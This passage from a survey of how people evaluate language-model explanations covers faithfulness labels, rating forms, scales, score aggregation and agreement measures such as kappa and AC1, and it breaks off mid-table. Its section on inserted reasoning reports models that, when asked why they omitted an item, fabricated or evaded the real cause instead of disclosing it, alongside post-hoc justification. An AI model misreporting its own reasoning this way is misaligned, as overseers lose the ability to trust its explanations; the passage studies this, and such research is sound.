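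2. They discussed disagreements and low-confidence cases, and refined their two broad reasons into eight signs.
3. They checked each other's labels against the signs and discarded any cases that they still could not resolve.

The instructions told them to ignore whether the answer was correct. A text with mistakes in it could still be faithful if the mistakes were the model's real reasoning. The table describes the eight signs in plainer words:

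| Reason | Share of unfaithful texts | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| *Post-hoc reasoning*: the model writes steps to justify an answer it has already settled on | 42% | One-sided attention to the chosen option; little analysis of the rejected options; earlier conclusions altered to fit the answer; confidence without good grounds |
| *Spurious reasoning chain*: the steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or answer | 58% | Skipped steps; unexplained reversals; weak or irrelevant reasons; mostly incoherent or irrelevant steps |

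Skipped steps were the most common sign, at 24% of unfaithful texts, followed by one-sided attention to the chosen option, at 20%. Shen and colleagues then compared the labels with the correctness of the answers:

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The paper concludes that a right answer is not enough to show that the reasoning is faithful. The correlation between correctness and faithfulness is only 0.29, and 49% of the texts have a wrong answer, an "unfaithful" label or both (the paper gives "nearly 40%").

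The experts labelled 52% of the texts with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers. These counts fit two interpretations. Models may make up more justifications when they don't know the answer, or the experts may have mistaken bad reasoning for unfaithful reasoning, since skipped steps and irrelevant reasons are also faults in an argument.

All eight signs are features of the text, and each could appear in a faithful explanation. For example, an explanation might leave out a step because the model also skipped it internally, so the gap would accurately reflect the model's reasoning. An unfaithful explanation can also show none of the signs. The explanation "9:00 to 9:50 is 50 minutes" has no gap, reversal or irrelevant reason, so an expert using the list would presumably label it faithful even if the hint had determined the answer.

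The published examples show how uncertain these labels can be. One question asks what "coma" originally stood for. The model said the word comes from a Greek word for deep sleep, concluded that it did not stand for a phrase, and chose the matching option. The recorded fault is that the model overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation, but it is hard to find a reversal in the text. In another example, the recorded reason is that the model "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning", which is a guess about how the model reached its answer.

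A third example shows clearer signs that an explanation may not match the model's reasoning. The question asks for the surname of a man named Bernie who became famous in New York in the mid-1980s for a controversial act. The model chose the right answer, Goetz, but connected the name to an invented story about a woman biting a man on the subway. The false story may mean that the answer came from somewhere else. But the model could also have relied on a garbled association between Goetz, the subway and the 1980s, in which case the explanation would be faithful even though it is wrong.

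The experts' final kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, after discussion and the removal of unresolved cases. Even without these steps, high agreement would show only that two people read the signs in the same way, and both could mistake a smooth explanation for a faithful one. Shen and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the signs match the model's actual decision process.

Their comparison of detection methods gives another reason for doubt. Some methods intervene on the model, for example by inserting a mistake into its reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. For logic questions answered by Llama 3.1, this test had a kappa of only 0.12 with the experts' labels, while a language model that judged the text alone reached 0.46. On algebra questions, where each step depends closely on the one before, the figures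 were much closer, at 0.54 and 0.63. Shen and colleagues conclude that interventions work only when they hit a critical step. That may be right, but a text-only judge would also do best if the experts' labels mostly reflected how the text reads.

### Readers' guesses about causes

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can see causes in a text when the right answer is known to researchers but hidden from the raters. They took reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for simple maths problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the removed one:

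$$c \text{ influences } t \quad \text{if} \quad M(q, P \setminus \{c\}) \not\approx M(q, P)$$

Here *M* is the model, *q* the problem, *t* the later sentence, *P* all the sentences before it, and *c* the candidate cause. The expression on the right compares what the model writes next when only *c* is missing with what it writes after the full text, and $\not\approx$ means the two differ in meaning.

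Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. They had to pick which of four sentences had changed a later sentence when removed, and they could see how the changed version began. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither prior experience with AI nor spending longer on a question helped.

Agreement was a poor guide to correctness. At least half of the participants chose the same sentence on 25 of the 50 questions, but the most popular choice was right on only 40% of these. The participants evidently had similar and usually mistaken ideas of how the text worked, since 80 independent readers can't have agreed this often by coincidence.

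The task is narrower than rating a whole explanation. In one item, the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the right choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Removing that remark changed what the model wrote next, but might not have changed the answer to the problem. A reader could miss such links and still identify the main reason for an answer. The result is strong evidence that people can't trace a model's process sentence by sentence, but weaker evidence about whether they can recognise a false reason for a label.

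### When researchers know the cause

Annotators can answer a question about a model's process if researchers tell them what to look for. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) set up such a case in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They used 50 requests, each with one item that almost always appears in the answer, such as Einstein for "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century". They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a reason to leave that item out, and the model continued as though it had written the sentence itself.

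Some insertions gave a plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others gave an extreme one, a hatred of humans. Afterwards the researchers asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein. Each model produced 100 lists per request in each condition:

| Model | Lists with the expected item: unaltered | Plausible reason inserted | Extreme reason inserted | Follow-up disclosed the plausible reason | Follow-up disclosed the extreme reason |
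|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The first three columns of figures show that the inserted reason caused nearly all of the omissions. DeepSeek-R1 left out the expected item in only 0.3% of unaltered lists but in 73.6% of those with the extreme reason. The last two columns give the share of follow-up answers that reported the inserted reason.

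A language model sorted the follow-up answers on this scale, and the researchers checked it against people. Three annotators who had not helped to develop the method sorted 500 answers into three categories:

- *Disclosure*: the answer gives the inserted reason, or something close to it, as the model's own reason for the omission.
- *Fabrication*: it gives a specific different reason that conflicts with the insertion and with the model's usual behaviour, such as that Einstein did most of his work before the 20th century.
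- *Evasion*: it stays vague, for example by observing that there are many great scientists to choose from.

The three annotators had an average pairwise kappa of 0.87, and the language model matched their majority on 93.6% of the answers. Most disagreements were over partial mentions, such as "I had some concerns about including" the item, which some annotators counted as disclosure and others as evasion.

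Knowing the cause helps because it splits one unanswerable question into two answerable ones. The researchers can test whether the inserted sentence changed the list by running the model with and without it, which requires no judgement about the explanation. The annotators then only have to compare the sentence with the explanation and decide whether the explanation includes it as a reason. Neither group has to understand the rest of the model. This is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, since the annotators learn the cause from an experiment and not from the explanation they are rating.

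The annotators still need an exact definition of "reports". Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 hint cases and found acknowledgement rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For the professor hint, two of the methods gave rates of 53.9% and 97.3%, and the kappa between them was 0.06. The method with the higher rate mostly checked for any mention of the professor, while the other checked whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. For example, "An expert says 'supported', but I will check: 9:00 to 9:50 is 50 minutes" mentions the hint without presenting it as the reason. Hao and colleagues required disclosures to match the inserted reason and present it as the model's own, which probably helped their annotators agree.

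The disclosure rates are less certain than the annotators' agreement. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question when the list had changed, and in another that they asked it for all 30,000 altered samples. If they asked it every time, many of the lists did include the item, so there was no omission to explain. Among the lists that left it out, DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate could then be as high as 63% for plausible reasons, but still only about 7% for extreme ones. In the conversations the paper prints in full, the model had also received a message saying that its reasoning section was private, which may have discouraged disclosure.

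The evidence also does not always support calling such an answer a "fabrication." In one of these conversations, the model said it left Einstein out of the top five partly for diversity of fields. Its reasoning after the insertion had considered covering a range of scientific fields, though this does not explain why Einstein was missing from a list that nearly always includes him. Annotators can be confident that such an answer omits the known cause, but researchers would have to test the other reasons it gives to show that they are all false.

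Annotators can measure how often a model's explanations report a known cause, such as a sentence that experimenters inserted to influence the label. This check can't show that an explanation is faithful as a whole, because the explanation could mention the inserted sentence and still leave out other influences. It also doesn't work for ordinary explanations, where there is no inserted sentence to look for.

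## Putting the questions into one form

Annotators usually answer several questions about the same explanation, and one answer can affect the next. Someone who has just agreed that an explanation supports the right label may be less inclined to call one of its details false. Kunz and colleagues tried to keep the answers apart by putting their five questions in three steps, with more to consider at each step:

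| Step | What raters consider | Questions (yes or no) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The explanation alone | Is it a well-formed sentence? Is its content factually correct? |
| 2 | The explanation and the label | Does it support the label? |
| 3 | Everything, including the question or premise | Does it give a valid reasoning path to the label? Does it add new information? |

At step 1, raters judge truth without considering the question or the label, so an irrelevant explanation can still pass. One model wrote "Cats are not called horses" in response to a question about breeding a stud bull. The statement is true, so it should pass step 1 and fail later. A false statement gets no credit at this step for supporting the right label.

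At step 2, raters see the label but not the question, so they can't use the question to fill in an argument that the explanation leaves out. They decide whether the explanation alone makes the label reasonable. However, an explanation can pass by naming its label. Kunz and colleagues had split ECQA so that each item had one answer option, labeled "justify" if the option was right and "refute" if it was wrong. "Car is not a correct option" fits the label "refute" but gives no reason for it. Other explanations may fail unfairly. "9:00 to 9:50 is 50 minutes" supports the claim about the ferry, but raters can't tell without knowing the claim. For tasks like this, raters should see the claim and the label but not the source.

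At step 3, raters use the full context and judge whether the explanation "convincingly explains how to get from the context to the label". A bare restatement should fail here because it doesn't connect the context to the label. The word "convincingly" also makes plausibility part of the judgment, so two raters could agree about the logic and still answer differently.

This order protects early answers from later information, but a rater who has marked an explanation false at step 1 may still be reluctant to call its reasoning valid at step 3. The steps also direct raters' attention without necessarily hiding anything. Raters had to consult the label anyway, because they could flag an item as "N/A" if they disagreed with the label. It is safer to hide the question and label until raters have submitted their judgement of truth, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did.

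### Adding a question about the source

The form has no direct question about whether the source supports each detail. The question about new information comes closest, but it doesn't separate added details from contradicted ones. "Mull is a Scottish island" and "There were 60 passengers" could both count as new. The question can also miss an added detail that combines words from the context. In one e-SNLI item, the premise has a dog biting a man, the hypothesis has an animal biting a man, and the gold explanation is "A dog is an animal". The explanation only recombines words from the input, although the premise doesn't state that a dog is an animal. This may be why raters found new information in 5.2% of the gold e-SNLI explanations.

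Step 1 also works poorly for particular facts, since raters can't tell whether there were 60 passengers on a ferry they know nothing about. A form for tasks with a source could therefore use four steps:

| Step | What raters see | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The explanation | Is it understandable? Are its general statements true? |
| 2 | The claim and the label as well | Would someone who accepted the explanation choose this label? |
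| 3 | The source as well | Does the source support each detail, contradict it or not mention it? |
| 4 | The results of a search as well | Is each remaining detail true? |

The "remaining" details at step 4 are those that the source doesn't support. If the source may be wrong, they also include any other details that the label depends on.

Recent forms differ in how well they separate these questions. *AnomalyJev* (2026), which evaluates explanations of defects in images, has a separate yes-or-no item for whether the explanation agrees with the model's stated verdict. Experts rated its explanations in random order without knowing which model wrote them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the lowest grade for "non-contradiction" covers explanations that contradict either the predicted label or the input text. An explanation could get that grade for giving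 the wrong number of passengers or for arguing that the claim is refuted when the label is "supported".

### How much do answers affect each other?

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, measured this carry-over, which psychologists call the halo effect. They had crowd workers rate 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 on coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality. Workers rated a text on one criterion per task in one condition and on all five at once in the other.

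When workers rated all the criteria together, the average scores barely changed, but each worker's scores for the same text became more alike. The average variance between criteria fell from 0.538 to 0.338 for reviews and from 0.558 to 0.404 for profiles. Asking everything at once therefore reduced the differences between criteria that a detailed form is supposed to reveal.

Some of this drop may not be a halo effect. The single-criterion tasks ran on different days, and a worker who is slightly stricter on some days will give more varied scores for that reason alone. Separate tasks also cost more. At Ito and Kashima's rates, five single ratings cost $0.10 and one combined rating cost $0.05. A cheaper compromise is to separate only the questions most likely to affect each other, as in the competition between text-generating systems reported in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End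 Natural Language Generation* (2019). Crowd workers rated how natural a sentence sounded without seeing the data it described, and rated its overall quality separately with the data in view.

### What the three-step form found

Kunz and colleagues took 200 random items from each of two datasets, ECQA and e-SNLI. For every item, three raters, all authors of the paper, judged the gold explanation and one from each of two models. The single-task model had learned only to write explanations, and the multi-task model had also learned to choose the label. Both were versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, so the scores say nothing about current systems, but they show what separate questions can reveal. The table gives the average share of "yes" answers:

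| Explanations | Well-formed | Factually correct | Supports label | Valid path | New information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA, gold | 60.3% | 59.3% | 68.2% | 49.0% | 17.3% |
| ECQA, single-task | 57.3% | 44.3% | 51.3% | 28.5% | 12.6% |
| ECQA, multi-task | 60.7% | 33.3% | 32.0% | 10.7% | 21.1% |
| e-SNLI, gold | 83.3% | 86.0% | 87.3% | 77.2% | 5.2% |
| e-SNLI, single-task | 86.8% | 75.5% | 80.7% | 67.0% | 1.8% |
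| e-SNLI, multi-task | 83.0% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 68.8% | 1.2% |

On ECQA, the multi-task model's sentences were as well formed as the gold ones, but raters rarely found a valid argument in them. Raters found one in only about half of even the gold explanations. One reason is that many of the "wrong" options are plausible. For example, one writer had to explain why an overflowing toilet could not be in an apartment, and wrote that it was not in the apartment.

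The multi-task model added the most new information on ECQA. Of the examples that raters flagged as containing new information, 63.7% were factually incorrect. Raters also answered "no" on correctness for 66.7% of all the multi-task model's ECQA explanations. If the 63.7% refers to that model, as the context suggests, its explanations with new information were no less accurate than the rest.

### Yes or no, four grades or seven points

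Yes-or-no answers are easy to report, but they force raters to make a firm choice about borderline cases. *e-ViL* asked whether an explanation justified the answer, using the same four grades, from "yes" to "no", as Yang and colleagues. When annotators rated gold explanations from three datasets, they chose one of the two weak options between 30% and 42% of the time, usually "weak yes". Most of these explanations would probably have passed on a yes-or-no form, and readers would not know how many passed only narrowly.

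Annotators in *e-ViL* also selected shortcomings from a list: the explanation misdescribed the image, didn't justify the answer sufficiently or made no sense. The website did not accept a "yes" with a shortcoming, or a "no" or "weak no" without one. This rule caught careless answers, but it also made the score for justification partly a measure of accuracy, because an explanation that justified the answer perfectly but misdescribed something irrelevant in the image could not get a "yes".

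Turning grades into numbers also assumes that the steps between them are equal. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, tested a way around this assumption. Annotators rated how complete a model's answer was, from "complete" through "missing minor" and "missing major" information to "missing all", and wrote down their reasons. GPT-4 then used each grade, its reasons and a scoring guide to assign a score from 0 to 100:

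| Grade | Equal steps | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100 | 100 |
| Missing minor | 66.7 | 78.6 |
| Missing major | 33.3 | 50.9 |
| Missing all | 0 | 0 |

The choice between equal steps and rescaled values can change which model scores higher. Suppose half of one model's answers are complete and half are missing everything, while all of another's are missing major information. With equal steps, the first model scores 50 and the second 33.3, but with the rescaled values the second scores 50.9 and the first still scores 50. The rescaled values depend on the scoring guide, which prescribed deductions of 5 to 30 points for minor omissions and at least 40 for major ones, so they aren't the true distances between grades. Publishing the share of answers at each grade is therefore better, because readers can then apply their own values.

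More grades also give raters more ways to differ over the same observation. In one of Wadhwa and colleagues' examples, several annotators noticed that an answer left out the same information about sherpas but disagreed about whether the omission was major or minor.

Likert scales, on which people usually choose a number from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, have both problems. Mishra and colleagues used a seven-point scale, and GPT-3.5's explanations averaged 5.83 for acceptability on commonsense questions and 5.89 on science questions. Raters clearly liked them, but the averages don't show how many explanations they would have rejected. Averages from different scales are also hard to compare. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), switching one automated rater to a seven-level scale lowered its humor scores by 7.63 percentage points, and switching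 it to a three-level scale raised its relevance scores by 5.87 points, while the order of the texts stayed nearly the same. People may react differently, but comparing averages across scales is risky without checking for such shifts.

The best scale depends on the question. A source supports a detail, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, so named categories work better than grades for checking details. Explanations support their labels to varying degrees, and a four-point scale can distinguish an explanation that proves its label from one that only makes it more likely.

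### One overall preference

A much quicker method is to show people two explanations and ask which is better. Their choice doesn't reveal their reasons, so Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the reasons afterwards in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*. They used existing human choices between models' answers to 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models, and to 80 questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Three language models scored the answers on 12 attributes, and three of the researchers scored a sample. The researchers then used a statistical model to predict people's choices from the scores.

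Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of preference scores, and correctness was in the top five for every rater on both datasets. Hallucination, defined as information absent from the source or context, was not in the top five for any rater, perhaps because mathematical questions leave little room for invented details. A high preference score is therefore no evidence that an explanation keeps to its source. The effects of correctness and plausibility are also hard to separate, because the language models scored all the attributes in a single prompt and one score could have affected another.

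Li and colleagues then ranked the models on each attribute separately using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1, all from 2023 or earlier, generally ranked highest, as they did in the overall preferences. But the separate rankings also showed differences that one overall ranking would have missed. On MT-Bench, GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4 on arithmetic accuracy and on avoiding self-contradiction, and Claude v1 did poorly on repetition.

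Direct ratings also explain only a little of what people prefer. In the Mishra study, crowd workers compared GPT-3.5's explanations with the gold ones from ECQA and chose GPT-3.5's about two thirds of the time. They also rated both on separate qualities. The choice of GPT-3.5's explanation had a rank correlation of 0.29 with its factuality, 0.28 with its sufficiency and 0.27 with its support for the answer. For the gold explanations, the correlations with factuality and support were 0.04 and 0.03. Asking for a preference is useful for finding out which text people like better, but it can't replace the separate questions.

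### Do highly rated explanations help anyone?

Kunz and colleagues tested whether the explanations that people rated higher were more useful to a classifier, a separate model that chose the label from the input and an explanation. Trained on each model's explanations, the classifier chose the right ECQA option 46.0% of the time with the single-task explanations and 46.8% with the multi-task ones, compared with 33.8% without any explanation. The single-task explanations gave the classifier no advantage over the multi-task ones, even though raters had found a valid path in them almost three times as often.

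The researchers suggest that even false or off-topic additions may have given the classifier useful hints. For a question about how an archaeologist felt on seeing fake artifacts, the multi-task model wrote an irrelevant sentence about the fear of being embarrassed, which might have pointed towards another answer option. But human ratings did have some relation to usefulness overall. The gold explanations were rated highest for validity and raised the classifier's accuracy to 94.5%, perhaps partly because many of them gave the label away.

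A classifier can benefit from text that would only confuse a person. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tested people directly. Five annotators answered each question, read a model's explanation and answered again. The researchers compared the majority answers before and after:

| Before | After | Category | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
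| Wrong | Right | Useful | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Right | Right | Unsure | 47.2% | 29.9% |
| Right or wrong | Wrong | Not useful | 35.0% | 54.9% |

StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and OpenBookQA has multiple-choice questions on elementary science. The "useful" figures look low partly because nobody could improve on an answer that was already right. After seeing the explanations, people corrected at least a third of their wrong first answers on StrategyQA and at least 22% on OpenBookQA. But no group answered twice without an explanation, and anyone who changes a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gets it right, so some corrections may have come from second thoughts.

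A more accurate model did not necessarily write more useful explanations. On StrategyQA, T5-Large answered 67.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 60.0%, but 44.1% of T5-Large's explanations were not useful, compared with 25.8% of GPT-3's.

Joshi and colleagues also had people rate the explanations on eight properties. Explanations with any one of these properties were slightly more likely to be useful, except for two properties, supporting the model's label and being free of irrelevant hallucinations. The exception for supporting the label makes sense because the label may be wrong.

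Usefulness can't be used to measure truth either. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, and the answer is yes. The explanation placed the start of that movement in the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, and gave Capone's birth year as 1888. Joshi and colleagues present the explanation as useful because people changed to the right answer, even though they also learned a false date.

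### Combining the answers

Once raters have answered several questions, it is tempting to average them. Suppose again that the ferry's record lists 40 passengers but there were really 45. If each "yes" scores 1 and each "no" scores 0, the averages for five explanations of the label "supported" are:

| Explanation | In the source? | True? | Supports the label? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "9:00 to 9:50 is 50 minutes." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
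| The same, plus "There were 40 passengers." | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "The ferry left Oban at 9:00." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| The same as the first, plus "Mull is a Scottish island." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The same as the first, plus "There were 60 passengers." | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

Three explanations score 0.67 for different reasons. One has a false detail, another has no link to the label, and the third adds something true that many readers would welcome. The average also penalizes "60 passengers" twice for one mistake, because the number is both false and absent from the source. An explanation with a sound argument and a wrong side detail therefore scores half as much as one with no argument.

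The wider literature gives little reason to expect scores on one criterion to substitute for scores on another. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) compares human scores on different criteria across six text-generation tasks, and most of the correlations are below 0.5.

The main alternatives are to report the minimum or to require a pass on every question. If an explanation has scores $q_1, \dots, q_k$ between 0 and 1, and $t_i$ is the pass mark for question *i*, then

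$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i, \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_i q_i, \qquad \text{pass} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q_i \ge t_i \text{ for every } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With yes-or-no answers, the minimum and the pass rule give the same score, and only the first ferry explanation gets a 1. With graded answers, the minimum shows how bad the worst fault is, but it treats a "weak yes" on truth the same as a "weak yes" on label support. The pass rule avoids this by setting a separate pass mark for each question. Valjakka and colleagues likewise counted a whole answer as hallucinated if one claim in it failed.

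Both rules become stricter as a form gets longer. If an explanation has a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it has a 73% chance of passing all three questions on a short form and a 53% chance of passing all six on a longer one. Scores from forms of different lengths are therefore not comparable. A trivial question about grammar could also make an otherwise excellent explanation fail.

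A *profile* gives a separate result for each question, so readers can tell which faults a model has. In *e-ViL*, a model called e-UG had an average explanation score of 68.5 out of 100, compared with 62.8 for the next best, RVT. Annotators found that e-UG's explanations misdescribed the image less often than RVT's (15.9% against 20.4%) and were less often nonsensical, which accounts for the higher score. But the two models failed to justify their answers about equally often (25.0% for e-UG and 24.2% for RVT), so the higher score doesn't mean that e-UG gave better arguments.

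A profile still can't show how many explanations were free of faults. If 80% of a model's explanations pass each of three questions, the share that passes all three could be anywhere from 40%, if every failure falls on a different explanation, to 80%, if the same explanations fail all three. Researchers therefore have to count the explanations that pass all three and report that figure alongside the profile. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) reports similar figures for claims, giving a rate for each type of hallucination and an overall rate for claims with at least one.

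Some combined scores also include whether the model's answer was right. *e-ViL* multiplies the average explanation score by the model's accuracy on the task, which amounts to giving every explanation of a wrong answer a zero. On one dataset, annotators rated RVT's explanations higher than those of another model, PJ-X (67.1 against 65.4), but RVT had the lower combined score (46.0 against 49.9) because it answered fewer questions correctly. The combined score is a sensible way to choose a system for users, but it can't show which model explains its answers better.

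The questions that belong in a pass rule depend on the use. For a summary of a patient's record, an explanation should fail if it adds anything that is not in the source. For a commonsense question, true additions are welcome, so the rule should require only that the explanation is true and supports the label. The sentence about Mull being a Scottish island would pass under that rule.

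## Agreement between annotators

When two people give the same explanation different scores, the result depends partly on who rated it. Researchers therefore have two or more annotators rate some of the same items and report how often their answers match. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measures of agreement, James (2026) distinguishes this consistency, called *reliability*, from *validity*, which is whether the answers measure what they are supposed to. High agreement doesn't establish validity. If a form told annotators to mark every number in an explanation as hallucinated, they would agree almost perfectly but be wrong about most of the numbers.

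### Four measures

When two annotators label the same details as "supported" or "hallucinated", *percent agreement*, $P_o$, is the share of details they label the same way. It is easy to understand, but two people who barely read the text can score highly if one label is much more common.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance. If they call shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the details "supported", then

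$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

$P_e$ is how often the annotators would agree if each kept their own totals of "supported" and "hallucinated" verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for anything worse.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement. $D_o$ is the share of pairs of answers to the same item that differ, and $D_e$ is the share that would differ by chance. For two possible answers,

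$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_e = \frac{M}{M-1}\, 2p(1-p),$$

where *M* is the total number of answers and *p* is the share of them that are "supported". Alpha works with any number of annotators, and it tolerates missing answers. James describes it as equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two annotators who choose between unordered categories. That is only roughly true, because alpha pools everyone's answers while kappa keeps each annotator's habits separate.

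*Gwet's AC1* has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance:

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{P_o - P_e'}{1 - P_e'}, \qquad P_e' = 2p(1-p).$$

*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports Gwet's objection that kappa's estimate of chance agreement can range from 0 to 1, when it should never exceed 0.5, because two people who choose between two answers by tossing a coin will match half the time. Gwet also assumed that annotators guess only on some items, and that they guess on fewer items when one answer is much more common. AC1's estimate of chance agreement is therefore at most 0.5 and falls as one answer becomes more common, whereas kappa's rises.

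Graded answers need an agreement measure that gives partial credit for near misses, such as weighted kappa. Otherwise, "yes" and "weakly yes" would count as the same amount of disagreement as "yes" and "no".

### When almost every detail is supported

The measures can differ widely on the same data. The table compares two sets of 100 details, each checked by annotators A and B:

| | Mostly supported | Evenly divided |
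|---|---|---|
| Both say "supported" | 90 | 46 |
| Both say "hallucinated" | 2 | 46 |
| Only A says "hallucinated" | 4 | 4 |
| Only B says "hallucinated" | 4 | 4 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

In the mostly supported set, each annotator says "supported" 94 times, so kappa's chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, and

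$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.887}{1 - 0.887} = 0.29, \qquad \text{AC1} = \frac{0.92 - 0.113}{1 - 0.113} = 0.91.$$

In the evenly divided set, chance agreement is 0.5 for both measures.

The 92% is the probability that the two annotators agree about a detail picked at random. The kappa of 0.29 measures how far their agreement exceeds chance. Two people who each flagged six of the 100 details at random would agree on about 89, and the annotators' 92 is 29% of the way from 89 to 100. When one annotator flags a detail in the mostly supported set, the other flags it too in only a third of cases (2 of 6), compared with 92% in the evenly divided set.

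The AC1 of 0.91 is much less reassuring than it looks. Two people who each flag 6% of details at random would have a kappa of about 0 but an AC1 of 0.87. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that AC1 can be positive even when annotators answer independently. A high AC1 on skewed data mainly reflects how rarely both annotators flag anything. Kappa is more informative if the ratings are meant to find the few hallucinated details.

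Kappa's critics rightly object that it can fall without any change in the annotators' skill. Suppose two annotators each catch 80% of hallucinated details and wrongly flag 5% of supported ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Their kappa would be 0.58 if half of the details were hallucinated but only 0.33 if 5% were. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that this problem tends to arise once one answer makes up more than about 60% of the total, and recommends AC1 in such cases. Kappas from studies with different shares of hallucinations are therefore not comparable. The 91.8% agreement on whole responses in RAGTruth corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.83 because hallucinated responses were common there. The same percentage would correspond to a much lower kappa for a model that rarely hallucinated.

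Kappa can be zero even when raters agree on almost every item. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored features of models for satellite and map data. For one feature, they agreed on 13 of 14 models but had a kappa of 0.00. This happens whenever one rater gives the same answer every time, because the other's answers then match it exactly as often as chance predicts. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.00 for a feature on which the raters agreed on all 14 models. With perfect agreement, the formula gives 1, or zero divided by zero if every score is the same, so this 0.00 must be a convention.

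The geospatial paper prefers AC1 in these cases, as does *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), where kappa also fell to 0.000 for some subsets. But if a rater never uses one of the answers, the data can't show whether that rater would recognise a case that deserved it. A kappa of zero is a poor measure of how often the raters agreed, but it does reflect the lack of evidence in the sample that they can tell good items from bad ones. Adding items with known faults would help more than replacing kappa with AC1.

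A negative kappa can also accompany high agreement. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, reports one quality on which two annotators gave the same score 78.6% of the time but had a kappa of −0.11. Both figures would result if, out of 14 items, one annotator marked down a single item and the other marked down two different ones. They would agree on the remaining 11 items but disagree on all three that either of them marked down.

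Small samples also make kappa less precise. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.65 for the kappa of 0.29, which is wide because the annotators flagged only ten details between them. For the evenly divided set, the interval is 0.73 to 0.95.

Many papers describe kappa values with Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that these boundaries were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. On this scale, the annotators' agreement in the table is "fair" in one set and "almost perfect" in the other, even though percent agreement is identical. The scale also doesn't apply to AC1, because AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable, according to *Some common statistical methods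 for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

Unused boxes on a checklist can inflate agreement in a similar way. Suppose a form has ten boxes for possible shortcomings. Annotators tick each of two boxes half of the time and agree about each on 60% of explanations, and nobody ticks the other eight. Percent agreement over all ten boxes is 92%. Using Menzner and Leidner's formulas for combining the boxes, AC1 is 0.91, but a version of kappa that gives no weight to unused boxes is 0.20. Adding more unused boxes would raise percent agreement and AC1 further. Agreement is better reported separately for each question, since it can vary a lot within one form, as it did in the study by Han and colleagues.

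Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose their main measure of agreement in advance and to report percent agreement, the share of each answer and at least one alternative measure. When two annotators answer a yes-or-no question, the four counts in the table would be enough, because readers could calculate every measure from them.

### Why raters disagreed about human explanations

The three raters in the study by Kunz and colleagues agreed less about the gold explanations than about those from the two models. These are the alphas for the five questions on their form:

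| Explanations | Well-formed | Factually correct | Supports label | Valid path | New information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
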